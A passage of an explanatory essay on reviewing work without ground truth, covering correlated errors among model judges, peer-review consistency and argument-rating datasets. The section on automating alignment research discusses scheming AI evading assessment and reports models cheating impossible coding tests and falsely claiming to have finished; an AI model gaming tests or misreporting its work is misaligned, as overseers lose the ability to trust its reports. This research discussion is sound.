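In a third case, three agents read the same specification and made the same mistake about the order of some bytes. A stronger agent corrected them without having seen their reasoning, so another reader can help without running anything.

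This is a field study by one operator. Agarwal wrote down many of the rules only after something had gone wrong, and did not test the parts of the method separately. The cases show that a unanimous panel can be wrong in either direction, but the study doesn't measure how often unanimous agents were right.

### Why agreement can be weak evidence

Suppose a reviewer confirms 80% of real flaws and 20% of imaginary ones. The reviewer is then four times as likely to confirm a real flaw as an imaginary one. If ten such reviewers make their errors independently, all ten are about a million times (4¹⁰) as likely to confirm a real flaw as an imaginary one.

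Now suppose that one imaginary flaw in 20 rests on a false assumption that all ten reviewers share. They will unanimously confirm at least 5% of imaginary flaws. Even if they confirm every real flaw, a real flaw is at most 20 times as likely as an imaginary one to be confirmed unanimously. Adding reviewers who share the assumption cannot raise that limit.

Statisticians describe this loss of information with an effective number of reviewers. Let *n* be the number of reviewers and *ρ* the average correlation between the errors of any two. It is 0 if their errors are unrelated and 1 if they always err on the same cases. Averaging *n* independent verdicts divides the variance of a single verdict by *n*. With correlated errors, the variance of the average is (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*)/*n* times that of a single verdict, so the panel is worth

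effective number = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*)

independent reviewers. For 80 reviewers with a correlation of 0.5, this gives 80/(1 + 79 × 0.5) = 80/40.5, or about two. The 0.5 is only an illustration, because Agarwal did not measure the correlation.

| Reviewers | Effective number, *ρ* = 0 | *ρ* = 0.1 | *ρ* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 1.8 | 1.3 |
| 10 | 10 | 5.3 | 1.8 |
| 80 | 80 | 9.0 | 2.0 |

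The effective number of reviewers can never exceed 1/*ρ*. Ten reviewers with a correlation of 0.1 are therefore worth more than any number with a correlation of 0.5. The formula assumes that all pairs of reviewers are about equally correlated, and it doesn't account for each reviewer's accuracy.

### How often models err together

Using models from different companies may not solve the problem, because different models often choose the same wrong answer. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured this using two sets of existing answers to multiple-choice questions, one covering 71 models and 14,042 questions and the other 349 models and 12,032 questions. When both models in a pair got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average in the first set and 42.3% in the second. If models had picked wrong answers at random,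 the rates would have been 33.3% and 12.7%.

Kim and colleagues found that models from the same company agreed more often on wrong answers, but so did more accurate models, even after the researchers allowed for other similarities. One Google model and one from the company Writer have no publicly stated connection, yet when both were wrong, they gave the same answer more than 99% of the time.

Random choice is a low baseline, because question writers try to make some wrong answers tempting. Some shared "errors" may also be correct answers that the answer key marks as wrong, as happened with the physics benchmarks discussed earlier. But neither explanation makes agreement more useful to a reviewer without an answer key.

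Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured how many independent judges a panel of nine models was worth. The models, which came from seven companies, read pairs of sentences and decided whether the first implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. An answer counted as an error if it differed from the majority view of 100 people. The average correlation between the models' errors was 0.39, so the nine were worth about 2.2 independent judges. At that correlation, a panel of any size would be worth no more than about 2.6.

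All nine models agreed on 319 of the 1,000 pairs and were wrong on 29 of them. Unanimous verdicts were therefore right 90.9% of the time, compared with 72.0% for majority verdicts overall. If the nine had judged independently, their unanimous verdicts would have been right about 99.99% of the time.

People had shown medium or high disagreement on two-thirds of the sentence pairs. Some of the models' errors may therefore have been reasonable minority readings, which could make their mistakes look more alike. However, Kohli also found an effective number of 2.0 on a different task, which was to choose the better of two responses.

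The panel had no clear advantage over its best member. It scored 72.0% and the best single model scored 71.8%, and on two further sets of questions the best model beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 percentage points. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports a similar result for 15 models. A majority vote was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best model was right on 90.5%. At least one model chose the right answer to 98.4% of the questions, but if each question had four options, 15 random guesses would include the right answer about as often.

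Panels can still be useful. *SynthAVE* (2026) used 21 combinations of model and prompt to judge labels for products in online shops. These 21 judges were equivalent to only about 2.6 independent ones, but the panel was more accurate than any single judge. Judges from the same model family had an average correlation of 0.53, compared with 0.34 for judges from different families, so a new family added more than a new prompt. A reviewer without an answer key does not know which model is best, so a panel may be a sensible choice even if one of its members would have done better alone.

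### When two committees disagree

Human reviewers often disagree, which at least shows that some of them may be wrong. The machine-learning conference NeurIPS has twice measured how often this happens by sending about a tenth of its submissions to two separate committees. In 2014, the committees made different decisions on 43 of 166 papers (26%), according to *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (Cortes and Lawrence, 2021). In 2021, they differed on 203 of 882 (23.0%), according to *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023).

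The 2021 figure counts 118 papers as agreements because their authors withdrew them after seeing the first reviews. The committees disagreed on 26.6% of the remaining papers. Random decisions with the same acceptance rate would have led to disagreement on 35.1% of all 882 papers.

The committees agreed mostly on rejections. In both years, each committee rejected about half of the papers that the other accepted. Many of these were close calls, and the disagreement in 2021 falls to 16.0% if borderline decisions count as agreements. But the committees reached opposite decisions on 24 papers even though the members of each committee agreed among themselves. An author who saw only one committee's reviews of such a paper would have had no sign that the decision was in doubt.

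If every paper has a right decision, one committee must be wrong whenever the two disagree. Disagreement on 23% of papers therefore means an average error rate of at least 11.5%. The rate could be as high as 88.5%, if the committees were also wrong on every paper where they agreed. If their errors were independent and equally common for good and bad papers, an error rate *e* would produce disagreement on 2*e*(1 − *e*) of papers, and 23% would imply an error rate of about 13%. But reviewers from the same field may well share biases, which would make the true rate higher.

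Cortes and Lawrence make the same point with an example. Two committees that accepted the papers with the most references would agree perfectly, but their decisions would not be correct. Some inconsistency may even be useful, because it gives an unusual kind of paper a chance with another committee.

Reviewers can also disagree without anyone having made a mistake, for example when they agree about what a paper shows but differ on how much novelty matters. For the 2014 conference, Cortes and Lawrence divided each score into the paper's quality, the reviewer's general leniency and that reviewer's own opinion of the paper. After they removed leniency, quality and opinion each accounted for about half of the variation. The quality part is what reviewers share, so it would include any bias they have in common, although Cortes and Lawrence describe it as objective.

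Later citations provide a rough check on the scores. Seven years after the conference, the scores of 414 accepted papers did not correlate significantly with their citation counts. Among rejected papers that later appeared elsewhere, those with higher scores tended to have more citations. Cortes and Lawrence conclude that the reviewers were good at identifying weak papers but poor at identifying strong ones. However, citations measure attention as well as quality, and accepted papers have similar scores, which makes a correlation harder to detect.

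In 2021, the conference rejected four papers that one committee had accepted, because the other committee had found what the organisers considered a fatal flaw. People can examine a specific flaw, whereas a second vote only shows that opinions differ. Even so, in two other cases the committees could not agree on whether a flaw was fatal.

### How much expert work a model judge can save

Experts who know the right answers can measure a reviewer's errors on a sample of cases. Their time is expensive, so developers hope to have a model judge do most of the work and experts check only a few cases. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, worked out how much this can save.

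Suppose developers want to know what share of a new model's answers are right. A model judge approves 80% of a large set of answers. In a small random sample, the judge approves 82%, but experts find that 75% are right. The developers can subtract the 7-point difference from 80% and estimate that 73% of the model's answers are right.

This correction removes the judge's bias on average, but the developers still need enough expert checks to measure the bias precisely. If *r* is the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the truth, the best possible method can reduce the number of expert checks by a factor of at most

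1 / (1 − *r*²).

Dorner and colleagues prove that *r*² is at most one-half if the judge is right at least half the time but no more often than the model it evaluates. The judge can then reduce the number of expert checks needed by at most half. If 1,000 checks would be enough without the judge, the developers still need at least 500 with it, however many answers the judge reviews.

The limit applies even when a judge usually agrees with the truth. Suppose a model gives 1,000 answers and 900 are right. A judge that approves them all agrees with the truth 90% of the time but gives no information about which answers are wrong. A judge that rejects all 100 wrong answers and 100 of the right ones also agrees with the truth 90% of the time. Its *r*² is about 0.44, which allows a saving of up to a factor of 1.8.

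The proof makes several assumptions:

- Each answer is either right or wrong, and the judge gives a yes-or-no verdict.
- The cases that experts and the judge review are random samples.
- The method gives the correct result on average and does not use the content of individual questions to predict the judge's errors.

A similar limit holds for the leading correction method when the judge gives a probability instead of a yes-or-no verdict. In experiments with yes-or-no verdicts on multiple-choice questions and chatbot responses, the possible saving stayed below a factor of two except when leading models judged a much weaker model.

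The limit is higher if judging is easier than answering. A judge that makes half as many mistakes as the evaluated model can save up to a factor of four. This is one reason witnesses are useful. The theorem concerns the overall share of right answers, so a weak judge may still find a particular error that an expert can then confirm.

All these savings require some ground truth. If nobody can establish the right answer for even a small sample, developers cannot measure the judge's bias or correct for it.

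### When later results do not expose mistakes

In many fields, later work provides the ground truth that reviewers lacked. 19th-century physicists widely believed that light travelled through a medium called the ether. Experiments by Michelson and Morley in 1887 and Einstein's theory of special relativity in 1905 eventually led physicists to abandon the idea. Bowkis and colleagues, who work at the UK's AI Security Institute, use this example to show that a field can make progress even when its experts judge badly, as long as later results expose their mistakes.

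They argue that AI alignment research may lack this protection. They consider a plan in which AI agents study whether the next generation of AI is safe to release, and each new generation then helps to assess the one after it. The final product is an estimate of the probability that the new system is *scheming*, or covertly pursuing a hidden goal. Their argument has four steps:

1. Researchers have to judge a system's safety from substitutes such as honesty tests, for the reasons given in "Deciding which claims can be checked", and that judgement is unreliable.
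2. Developers train the agents partly on human approval. This removes errors that reviewers notice and leaves those that they miss.
3. Later research builds on the remaining errors. If an agent proposes a flawed measure of honesty and other agents try to improve scores on it, all their results inherit the flaw.
4. The final assessment looks convincing, and developers release a dangerous system before anyone discovers the mistake.

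The assessment can be wrong even if every study is sound within its stated assumptions. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers that each give evidence that a system is not scheming, but that all rely on the same theory of how AI agents behave.

Some invented numbers show how much this could matter. Suppose the initial risk of scheming is 20%, and each paper's result is twice as likely if the system is safe. Ten independent results would together be 2¹⁰, or 1,024, times as likely if the system is safe, and would reduce the risk to about 0.02%. Now suppose there is a 10% chance that the shared theory is wrong, in which case none of the ten results is informative and the risk is still 20%. The overall risk is then about 2%, roughly 80 times the first estimate. Another ten papers based on the same theory would barely change the overall risk.

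Bowkis and colleagues expect such errors to be harder to find in AI research than in human research. Agents can share training data and even weights, the numbers that determine a model's behaviour. They may also make mistakes that people do not think to look for. For example, an agent might name a file "scheming_test.py" and so reveal to a model that it is being tested. Agents can also produce more research than people have time to review, and may eventually use arguments that people cannot follow.

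The paper cites developers' tests with impossible programming tasks as evidence that models already produce misleading work. Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely stated that it had finished in 29% of samples. But the developers detected these cases, so these rates don't measure how many errors reviewers miss.

### The case for experiments and proofs

Carlsmith thinks people have a real chance of automating alignment research safely, although he considers failure plausible. His first target is AI systems that match the best human experts, rather than superhuman researchers. People can already evaluate those experts' work to some extent, but evaluating an AI system's work may be harder, because people often have good reason to believe that a human colleague is trying to get the right answer.

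According to Carlsmith, experiments and formal methods, such as mathematical proof, can provide feedback on much of the work. Biology and physics rely on the same kinds of feedback, and people have a fairly good record of evaluating research in those fields. Companies that want AI to do such research will have to solve many of the same evaluation problems, so they have a commercial reason to work on them.

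Carlsmith expects conceptual research to be harder to evaluate, and proposes using automated experiments to find out which methods of supervision work for it. For example, researchers could train a model on problems of difficulty 1 and test it on problems of difficulty 2. This would provide some evidence about difficulty 3, where they cannot evaluate the answers well. He accepts that combining all the evidence into a judgement about safety is partly conceptual, but is cautiously optimistic that building the first expert-level AI researchers will not require major conceptual advances that nobody can test.

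### Testing the two arguments

The OpenSSL case supports Carlsmith's view for questions that an experiment can settle. Ten reviewers made the same false assumption, and running the software showed that it was false. A proof can be just as decisive, but only about the statement it proves.

A weakness of his proposal to work up through levels of difficulty is that success at the easier levels cannot show whether a model has learned to find the right answer or to satisfy the human judges. Suppose the judges are reliable at difficulties 1 and 2 but make predictable mistakes at difficulty 3. Both kinds of model will behave the same way at the first two levels and differ only at the third, where the judges may prefer the wrong answer.

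Researchers could study this problem with tasks that only experts can judge, a type of test that Bowkis and colleagues recommend. They could train a model on the approval of non-experts, then ask experts to score its answers to the hardest questions. Mostly correct answers would strengthen the case for Carlsmith's optimism, while persuasive but wrong answers would support the concern about training on human approval. Neither result would show what happens on questions that experts cannot judge.

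Bowkis and colleagues' prediction also needs testing, since they do not measure whether AI research contains more undetected errors than comparable human research. They suggest that one team use an agent to hide errors in papers while another team looks for them with AI help. Agents could also attempt research problems that people solved after the agents' training data ended, so that the experimenters have answers the agents have not seen. This second test would be a useful addition because planted errors may be easier or harder to find than natural ones.

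Some features of AI research could make errors easier to find. A person can rerun the same agent with different instructions, or have many agents repeat an experiment, which would be slow and expensive with human researchers. AI reviewers also found problems in the *Nature* papers discussed earlier that human reviewers had missed. But repeating an experiment does not help if every repetition relies on the same mistaken theory.

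The disagreement therefore depends largely on whether shared assumptions make predictions that someone can safely test. If the theory behind the ten papers makes such predictions, one experiment could reveal a problem with all ten, just as one run of OpenSSL overturned ten reviews. If it doesn't, reviewers can only state the assumption and judge how much depends on it, using the methods in "Reviewing work that has no checkable answer".

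## Reviewing work that has no checkable answer

A reviewer can't look up, derive or test the answers to some questions, such as whether a voting system is fair. *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2025) calls a question *conceptual* if nobody has realistic access to the right answer or to an accepted method for finding it, but people can still make progress by weighing arguments.

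A reviewer of work that has no checkable answer can find false premises, dismiss bad objections and identify the judgements the conclusion depends on, but cannot show that the conclusion is right. The steps below start with those that give the firmest results.

| Step | What it can establish | What it cannot establish |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Take out every premise that an outside check can settle, and check it. | Whether those premises are true | Whether the remaining judgements are sound |
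| 2. Make each criticism name the claim it attacks and say why that claim is false. | What the dispute is about | Whether the criticism is right |
| 3. Rate the criticisms instead of the conclusion. | How much each one weakens the argument, in the raters' opinion | Which conclusion is right |
| 4. Compare the ratings with fresh expert judgements. | Whether the reviewer still agrees with the experts | Whether the experts are right |
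| 5. Look for indirect signs of poor judgement. | Carelessness, copying or unstable opinions | The absence of errors that all reviewers share |
| 6. Give a verdict or abstain. | Which points remain open | What to do about them |

### Checking the premises first

Suppose a report recommends that a town elect its mayor by approval voting, in which residents vote for as many candidates as they like and the candidate with the most votes wins. The report argues that this system is simple, removes the need to vote strategically, and is fairer than the present one.

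Fairness is a matter of judgement, but the reviewer can check much of the rest. To test simplicity, they can give residents sample ballots and count the mistakes. They can test the claim that approval voting makes strategy unnecessary with a short derivation, which Cooper and colleagues give in a similar example. Suppose Alice likes candidates A and B almost equally and strongly dislikes C. A vote for both A and B reflects her opinion best. But if C has no chance of winning, her vote for B can only hurt A, so she has a strategic reason to vote for A alone.

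The reviewer removes the false premise and checks whether the other premises still support the conclusion. The recommendation may hold even without that premise, because the present system may require even more strategy.

Some factual premises take too much work to check. Cooper and colleagues told their raters to verify logical claims as far as is practical and empirical claims where this is easy, and otherwise to estimate the probability that the claim is true. A reviewer who does this should label the estimate as one, so that readers don't mistake it for the result of a check.

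### Criticisms that give a reason

The criticism "The report does not prove that approval voting is fairer" applies to almost any argument about fairness and gives the author nothing specific to answer. A more useful criticism would be: "The report says that approval voting lets people express their preferences fully. It does not, because someone who loves A and merely tolerates B has to mark both the same way. A's own supporters could therefore help elect B."

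The raters' instructions make the same distinction. A critique that says only that a text fails to justify its claims generally scores zero for strength. One that singles out a particular claim as unjustified still scores low unless the claim is obviously doubtful. A critique generally scores much higher if it argues that the claim is false. Appeals to authority score nothing, so the fact that most philosophers reject a theory does not count against it unless the critique also gives their reasons.

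This rule has a drawback, because an important claim may lack support even though the reviewer has no evidence against it. If the report gives the cost of the change as £20,000 without a source, the reviewer should list the figure as an open question and ask for the calculation, but not call it an error, because a missing source doesn't show that the figure is wrong.

### Rating arguments instead of conclusions

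People who disagree about a conclusion can often agree about the quality of an argument. Utilitarianism holds that the right action is the one that produces the most good overall. One objection is that the theory breaks down when the amount of good is infinite. Supporters and opponents can both see, for example, that this objection is nearly irrelevant to someone who defends the theory only for finite cases.

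Cooper and colleagues used this idea to build a dataset of 951 critiques of 442 short texts on subjects such as ethics, politics, decision theory and AI safety. Language models wrote 478 of the critiques. Experts scored each critique from 0 to 1 on several dimensions, including these five:

| Dimension | Question for the rater |
|---|---|
| Centrality | How much would the text's argument suffer if the claims under attack were false? |
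| Strength | How far does the critique refute those claims? |
| Correctness | How much of what the critique says is true? |
| Clarity | Can a careful reader work out what the critique means? |
| Dead weight | How much of the critique contributes nothing? |

The raters also recorded whether the critique kept to a single issue and gave it an overall score.

Multiplying centrality by strength gives the share of the argument that the critique refutes. Suppose a text's argument is that Z is 75% likely because X and Y each have an independent 50% chance of being true and either would be enough for Z. Disproving X would cut the probability of Z by one-third, to 50%, so a critique of X has a centrality of about 0.33. If the critique only halves the probability of X, its strength is 0.5 and the product is about 0.17. This matches a direct calculation, in which the probability of Z falls by one-sixth,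 from 75% to 62.5%.

The product of centrality and strength is more reliable than either score alone. For the critique about Alice, one rater gave a centrality of 0.50 and a strength of 0.67, while another gave 0.34 and 0.94. They disagreed about what the critique was attacking, but both products are about one-third, and both raters gave an overall score of 0.35.

### The is–ought example

Philosophers have long debated whether a conclusion about what someone ought to do can follow from facts alone. One text in the dataset claims that it can, and offers this argument:

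1. Aunt Dahlia believes that Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline.
2. Everything Aunt Dahlia believes is true.
3. So Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline.

The text says both premises are purely factual. One critique objects that the first premise already contains an "ought", but that premise only reports what Aunt Dahlia believes and could be true even if nobody had any moral duties. Three raters gave the critique overall scores of 0, 0 and 0.05. It still received full marks for centrality, because the argument would fail if the objection were right.

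Another critique attacks the second premise. If everything Aunt Dahlia believes is true, then whenever she believes that someone ought to do something, they ought to do it. That is a moral claim, so the argument does not start from facts alone. This critique scored 0.95, 1 and 1.

Both critiques are clear and short, and both conclude that the argument fails. Someone who rated only their conclusions would give them the same score. Claude Opus 4 made a similar mistake when it treated a report of a moral belief as a moral claim, and so gave the bad critique an overall score of 0.9.

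### How well the raters agreed

To measure agreement, four raters scored the same 52 critiques without seeing one another's scores, and two more scored part of the set. They then discussed their differences for seven to eight hours, but were not supposed to change a score just because others disagreed.

The researchers measured how far each rater's scores were from the final average, with the overall score usually counting for half. The raters' average gaps ranged from 0.081 to 0.127 before the discussion and from 0.058 to 0.069 afterwards. The gap for GPT-5, the best model tested, was 0.169.

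Discussion may not fully explain the smaller gaps. Emery Cooper, who rated 946 of the 951 critiques, rechecked most of her scores for this set before the meetings, which alone reduced her gap from 0.123 to 0.077. The later gaps also look smaller because the final average includes each rater's own final scores.

The raters largely agreed about the strength of one critique though they disagreed about whether its conclusion was right, which supports the idea behind the dataset. Three large disagreements remained. In one, the raters found each other's readings of the text implausible. Another was about how convincing an imagined example was. The last was about a critique of a proposal to make every residential district match the country's ethnic proportions, by relocating households if necessary. The critique was that people have a right to choose where they live. Its overall scores ranged from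 0.13 to 0.70, partly because the raters disagreed about whether the proposal already accounted for this obvious objection.

### How well models rate arguments

Cooper and colleagues also tested whether models could tell which of two critiques of the same text was better. Mistakes counted for more when Emery Cooper had seen a larger gap in quality between the two. GPT-5 had an average error of 0.080, compared with 0.173 for random guessing. Extra reasoning before the answer had little effect. With it, the error fell from 0.090 to 0.086 for Claude Opus 4.1 and rose from 0.098 to 0.112 for Claude Sonnet 4, but both changes were within the margin of error. The researchers suspect that models learn to reason mainly on mathematics and code, and that this training does not carry over to conceptual questions.

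*Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026) describes a larger version of the dataset, with 1,461 critiques of 560 texts. According to the research group Epoch AI, a model's score is the correlation between its overall ratings and the experts' average ratings, multiplied by 100. Because the experts' ratings are noisy, even an ideal model would probably score only about 85. In August 2026, the best models still scored well below that.

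High scores would not necessarily show good judgement, because a model could do well by recognising the writing style. In the original dataset, most of the critiques written by models were weak, and the long ones written by the researchers were almost always strong. The raters did not see who had written a critique but could often guess. Few texts had a good mix of strong and weak critiques. Most of the ratings came from one person, so a model that matched them perfectly would also reproduce her mistakes.

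### Judging research proposals

Research funders have to choose between proposals before anyone knows the results. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026), a study from Anthropic, tested whether models can make such choices in AI safety research. It used the preferences of experienced researchers in place of ground truth.

Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals for 45 research questions. Ten researchers with six months to four years of experience in AI safety assessed them. Four researchers scored each proposal from 1 to 5 on their own, then discussed their scores in pairs and revised them. Two proposals became a test case only if the same researcher had scored them at least two points apart and was strongly confident after the discussion. This produced 92 test cases.

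The best model, Claude Fable 5, chose the researcher's preferred proposal 60% of the time. With so few cases, even that is only narrowly above chance, and the other models did not do clearly better than chance. Baig and colleagues estimate that human experts would score 77%, based on the scores of researchers who had not taken part in the same discussion.

The human figure applies only to clear preferences, and researchers agreed much less often when the comparison included every judgement. The table covers proposals that answered the same question.

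| Judgements | Agreement with researchers outside the discussion | Comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Before discussion, any confidence | 53% | 370 |
| After discussion, any confidence | 49% | 353 |
| Before discussion, strong confidence | 59% | 76 |
| After discussion, strong confidence | 68% | 65 |
| After discussion, strong confidence, scores at least two points apart | 83% | 19 |

Without filtering, one expert's preference barely predicted another's. Discussion did not raise overall agreement, but it may have made strong confidence more informative.

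Recordings of the discussions show that about a third of the disagreements between researchers arose because one of them had misread the proposal or did not know about earlier work, or because both found the text confusing. A second reading or a clearer proposal could settle many of these. Another 23% came from different expectations about facts, such as how well a technique would work in new situations, and 21% came from different views of how much importance, novelty and feasibility should count.

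Reversing the order of two proposals also changed a model's stated probability by up to 25 percentage points. Models gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the original question, although they were instructed not to. Hiding the question raised accuracy by 17 points on the 18 pairs whose proposals shared a question.

Nobody carried out the proposals, so the study can't show whether the preferred ones would have led to better research. *SoundnessBench* (Ho, Liu and colleagues, 2026) instead uses reviewers' soundness scores as a substitute for ground truth, with 1,099 proposals reconstructed from papers submitted to a machine-learning conference. The sample is much larger, but conference reviewers also disagree and can share biases.

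### Going back to the experts

Experts cannot rate everything, so a model often has to imitate their judgement. Its score is a *proxy* for theirs, meaning a substitute that is easier to get. A proxy that works well at first can fail once authors start writing to score well on it. For example, rewording a paper can raise its AI review score without improving the research.

Ye and Benton (2026), in *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, studied this problem in the training of models. One version of their method works as follows:

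1. Train the model to earn high scores from the proxy.
2. After every 50 training steps, ask the expert to judge about 100 new pieces of work.
3. If the expert's scores have fallen significantly, stop training.
4. Collect written feedback from the expert on the latest work.
5. Use the feedback to correct the proxy, then resume training.

Ye and Benton trained a small model, Qwen3-8B, to write short stories and Claude Haiku 4.5 to plan experiments in AI alignment. They measured each method's improvement as a percentage of the improvement from training directly on the expert's scores. With a fixed proxy, the story writer achieved 8% and the experiment planner 39%, even though the researchers stopped each run near its best point.

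Rewriting the proxy's instructions after each round of feedback raised the result for stories to as much as 35% but did not help with experiment plans. Regularly retraining the proxy on the expert's feedback worked much better. The story writer then achieved about 80% of the possible improvement with up to 20 times fewer expert judgements than direct training, and the full improvement with three times fewer. The experiment planner achieved the full improvement with ten times fewer.

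Written feedback mattered, because when the proxy learned only from the expert's numerical scores, training against it began to make the stories worse within 200 steps of every update.

The "expert" was a stronger Claude model in both experiments, and each method had only one or two runs. Human experts may be less consistent and are certainly slower. The method only keeps the proxy close to the expert, so if the expert approves of persuasive errors, the corrected proxy will learn to approve of them too.

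A reviewer can apply the same idea by regularly asking experts to judge a small random sample of recent work. Old samples are less useful because authors may have adapted since. If the reviewer's scores keep rising while the experts' scores fall, the reviewer's scores no longer measure what they should.

### Indirect signals

When nobody can check a verdict, there may still be signs of whether it came from careful and honest judgement. These signs can miss an error that all the reviewers share. For example, everyone who reviews the voting report might assume that residents will usually vote for several candidates, when most would vote for only one.

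**Sealed verdicts.** Each reviewer writes down a verdict, the reasons for it and their confidence in it before seeing anyone else's. This prevents copying and shows how much the reviewers disagree. They can then discuss the case and revise their verdicts, but should keep the originals, as Cooper and colleagues did. Reviewers who all share the assumption about residents would still reach the same verdict.

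**Debate.** One reviewer argues for the report, another argues against it, and a third person judges. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed a version of this for AI systems in 2018. The hope is that a judge who could not assess the whole report can follow a dispute about one step of it. A debater can prevent this by making an argument so long or tangled that nobody can find the flaw. Cooper and colleagues consider this problem at least as relevant in philosophy as elsewhere, which is one reason they ask raters to score clarity. Debaters also won't question an assumption they share, such as that residents will vote for several candidates. A judge who shares it too may even prefer the side that relies on it more.

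**Consistency.** The reviewer answers the same question in different words, or answers related questions that constrain one another. For instance, someone who gives a 30% chance that turnout will rise cannot reasonably give a 40% chance that turnout will rise and a moderate will also win. ACCoRD, one of the tests in the Conceptual Reasoning Index, contains nearly 14,000 such constraints, and its developers have approved 567 of them by hand. *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (2026) uses a different test, in which a model writes something to meet a criterion and later judges whether the writing meets it.

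If answers are inconsistent, at least one is unreliable, but consistent answers can all be wrong. *BaRDa* (2023), which measures how often models accept the premises of an inference but reject its conclusion, notes that this measure ignores whether the models' beliefs are true. The mistake about residents could recur however the question is worded.

**Predictions.** Some judgements imply a prediction that someone can score later. A supporter of the voting report might give a 90% chance that more than half of the ballots in the first election will contain several votes. A common penalty is (*p* − *x*)², where *p* is the stated probability and *x* is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. A 90% forecast gets a penalty of 0.01 if it is right and 0.81 if it is wrong, while a 50% forecast gets 0.25 either way. Reviewers minimise their expected penalty by stating the probability they believe.

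This prediction would expose the shared mistake, but other predictions might not. If the reviewers predict that other voting experts will praise the reform, and those experts make the same assumption, the prediction will come true. *TastyBench*, a test of research judgement, has a similar weakness. Models have to predict how quickly papers will gather citations, which the test's developers suspect is a flawed measure of quality. If a whole field is excited about a bad idea, a reviewer who shares the excitement will predict its citations well. Reviewers also learn little about the proposals they reject, since those may never go ahead.

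### The Bayesian truth serum

Drazen Prelec, now at MIT, published a way of encouraging honest answers to questions whose answers nobody can verify. His *Bayesian truth serum* (2004) asks people for their own answer and for a prediction of how others will answer. An answer scores well if it is more common than people predicted. Weaver and Prelec (2013), in *Creating Truth-Telling Incentives with the Bayesian Truth Serum*, give the formula as

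score = log (actual share of people who gave the answer / geometric mean of the predicted shares).

Suppose 100 reviewers judge whether strategic voting is a decisive objection to the report. Thirty answer "yes", but all 100 had predicted that 20% would. With natural logarithms, "yes" scores log(0.30/0.20) = log 1.5, or about 0.41. "No" scores log(0.70/0.80), or about −0.13, although most reviewers chose it.

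The incentive to be honest depends on people treating their own opinion as evidence about what others think. Weaver and Prelec explain this with a survey that asks whether people have exaggerated their tax deductions. Suppose exaggerators predict that 60% of people have exaggerated, and non-exaggerators predict 40%. An exaggerator believes the true share is about 60% but expects the average prediction to be lower, because others will underestimate it. They therefore expect "yes" to be surprisingly common. Non-exaggerators expect the same of "no", so everyone expects an honest answer to score best.

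Weaver and Prelec tested the method by asking 133 people which of 72 names and terms they recognised. A third of the items were made up, which the participants did not know. Some participants could win $25 if their truth-serum score was in the top third, while others could win $25 by lottery. The first group claimed to recognise fewer of the made-up items but about as many of the real ones. This held even when participants earned an extra 10 cents for every item they claimed to recognise.

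The theory assumes a large group of people who start with the same beliefs and update them correctly, and these assumptions are unlikely to hold exactly in practice. Weaver and Prelec write that honesty is the best policy on average even in very small groups. However, *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning* (2026) cites a 2012 counterexample with three participants, a typical size for a review panel. A single prediction of 0% can also make a score infinite, so users have to set a minimum prediction.

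The method shows only what people believe, even when it works perfectly. *Crowdsourced Judgement Elicitation with Endogenous Proficiency* (2013) points out that the method's designers intended it for questions that may have no true answer. If the 30 reviewers who answered yes had all misunderstood approval voting, their answer would still score 0.41.

Reviewers may also avoid the work of forming an opinion. *Peer prediction* methods score people by comparing their answers with those of others. In *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth*, Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown (2016) proved that such methods cannot rule out people coordinating on a signal that takes little effort to observe. For example, students who grade one another's essays could all give high marks to long ones and score well without reading them. If a trusted grader can mark a few essays, a simpler scheme works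 better. It compares each student with that grader some of the time and gives a fixed reward otherwise.

Peer prediction has also shown some promise with language models. In *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (Qiu, Carroll and Allen, 2026), an answer scores well if it helps a separate model predict the answers of others. If reading one answer raises the probability this model assigns to another answer from 20% to 30%, the first answer again scores log 1.5. The researchers trained an 8-billion-parameter model to give deceptive answers, then retrained it on these scores. It recovered most of its lost accuracy, even though the predicting model was about 60 times smaller.

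The questions in that experiment had known answers, which the researchers used only to measure the results. Only one of the four models that supplied answers had instructions to deceive, so the experiment does not show what happens when most of them make the same mistake. Qiu and colleagues also leave open how to prevent models from colluding.

### When to abstain

A reviewer should abstain from a verdict on the conclusion in any of these situations:

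- The verdict depends on a premise that nobody has checked, and plausible assumptions about it lead to different verdicts.
- The text has two reasonable readings that lead to different verdicts, and the author has not said which is right.
- The reviewer's answer changes when the question has different wording or the options appear in a different order.
- Independent reviewers still disagree after they have discussed the case and corrected any misreadings.

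A reviewer who abstains on the conclusion can still report a false premise or a strong objection. The reviewer should also say what is undecided and what information would settle it. For the voting report, the reviewer might write: "Approval voting does not eliminate strategic voting. Whether it would be an improvement depends mainly on how many residents would vote for more than one candidate, which nobody has measured."

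The proposal study shows how much a strict standard can reduce coverage. If researchers had kept only the judgements in which they were strongly confident after discussion, agreement with others would have risen from 49% to 68%, but only 65 of the 353 comparisons (about 18%) would have remained. The 68% figure measures agreement, not accuracy, so strong confidence alone is not enough to justify a verdict.

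The council still has to decide, and keeping the present system is also a decision. It could take a reversible step by using approval voting for one election to a minor committee, then return to the old system unless it votes to continue. The ballots would show how many people choose several candidates.

Suppose a permanent change would cost the town £200,000 if it failed, and the council thinks failure is as likely as success, so the expected loss is £100,000. A £20,000 trial that reliably reveals a failure reduces the expected loss to the cost of the trial. If the trial would reveal only half of all failures, the expected loss is £20,000 + 0.25 × £200,000 = £70,000, so the trial is still worthwhile. If it would reveal none, it adds £20,000 to the expected loss. The council should therefore ask what the trial could show before paying for it, and decide in advance which results would end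 the experiment.

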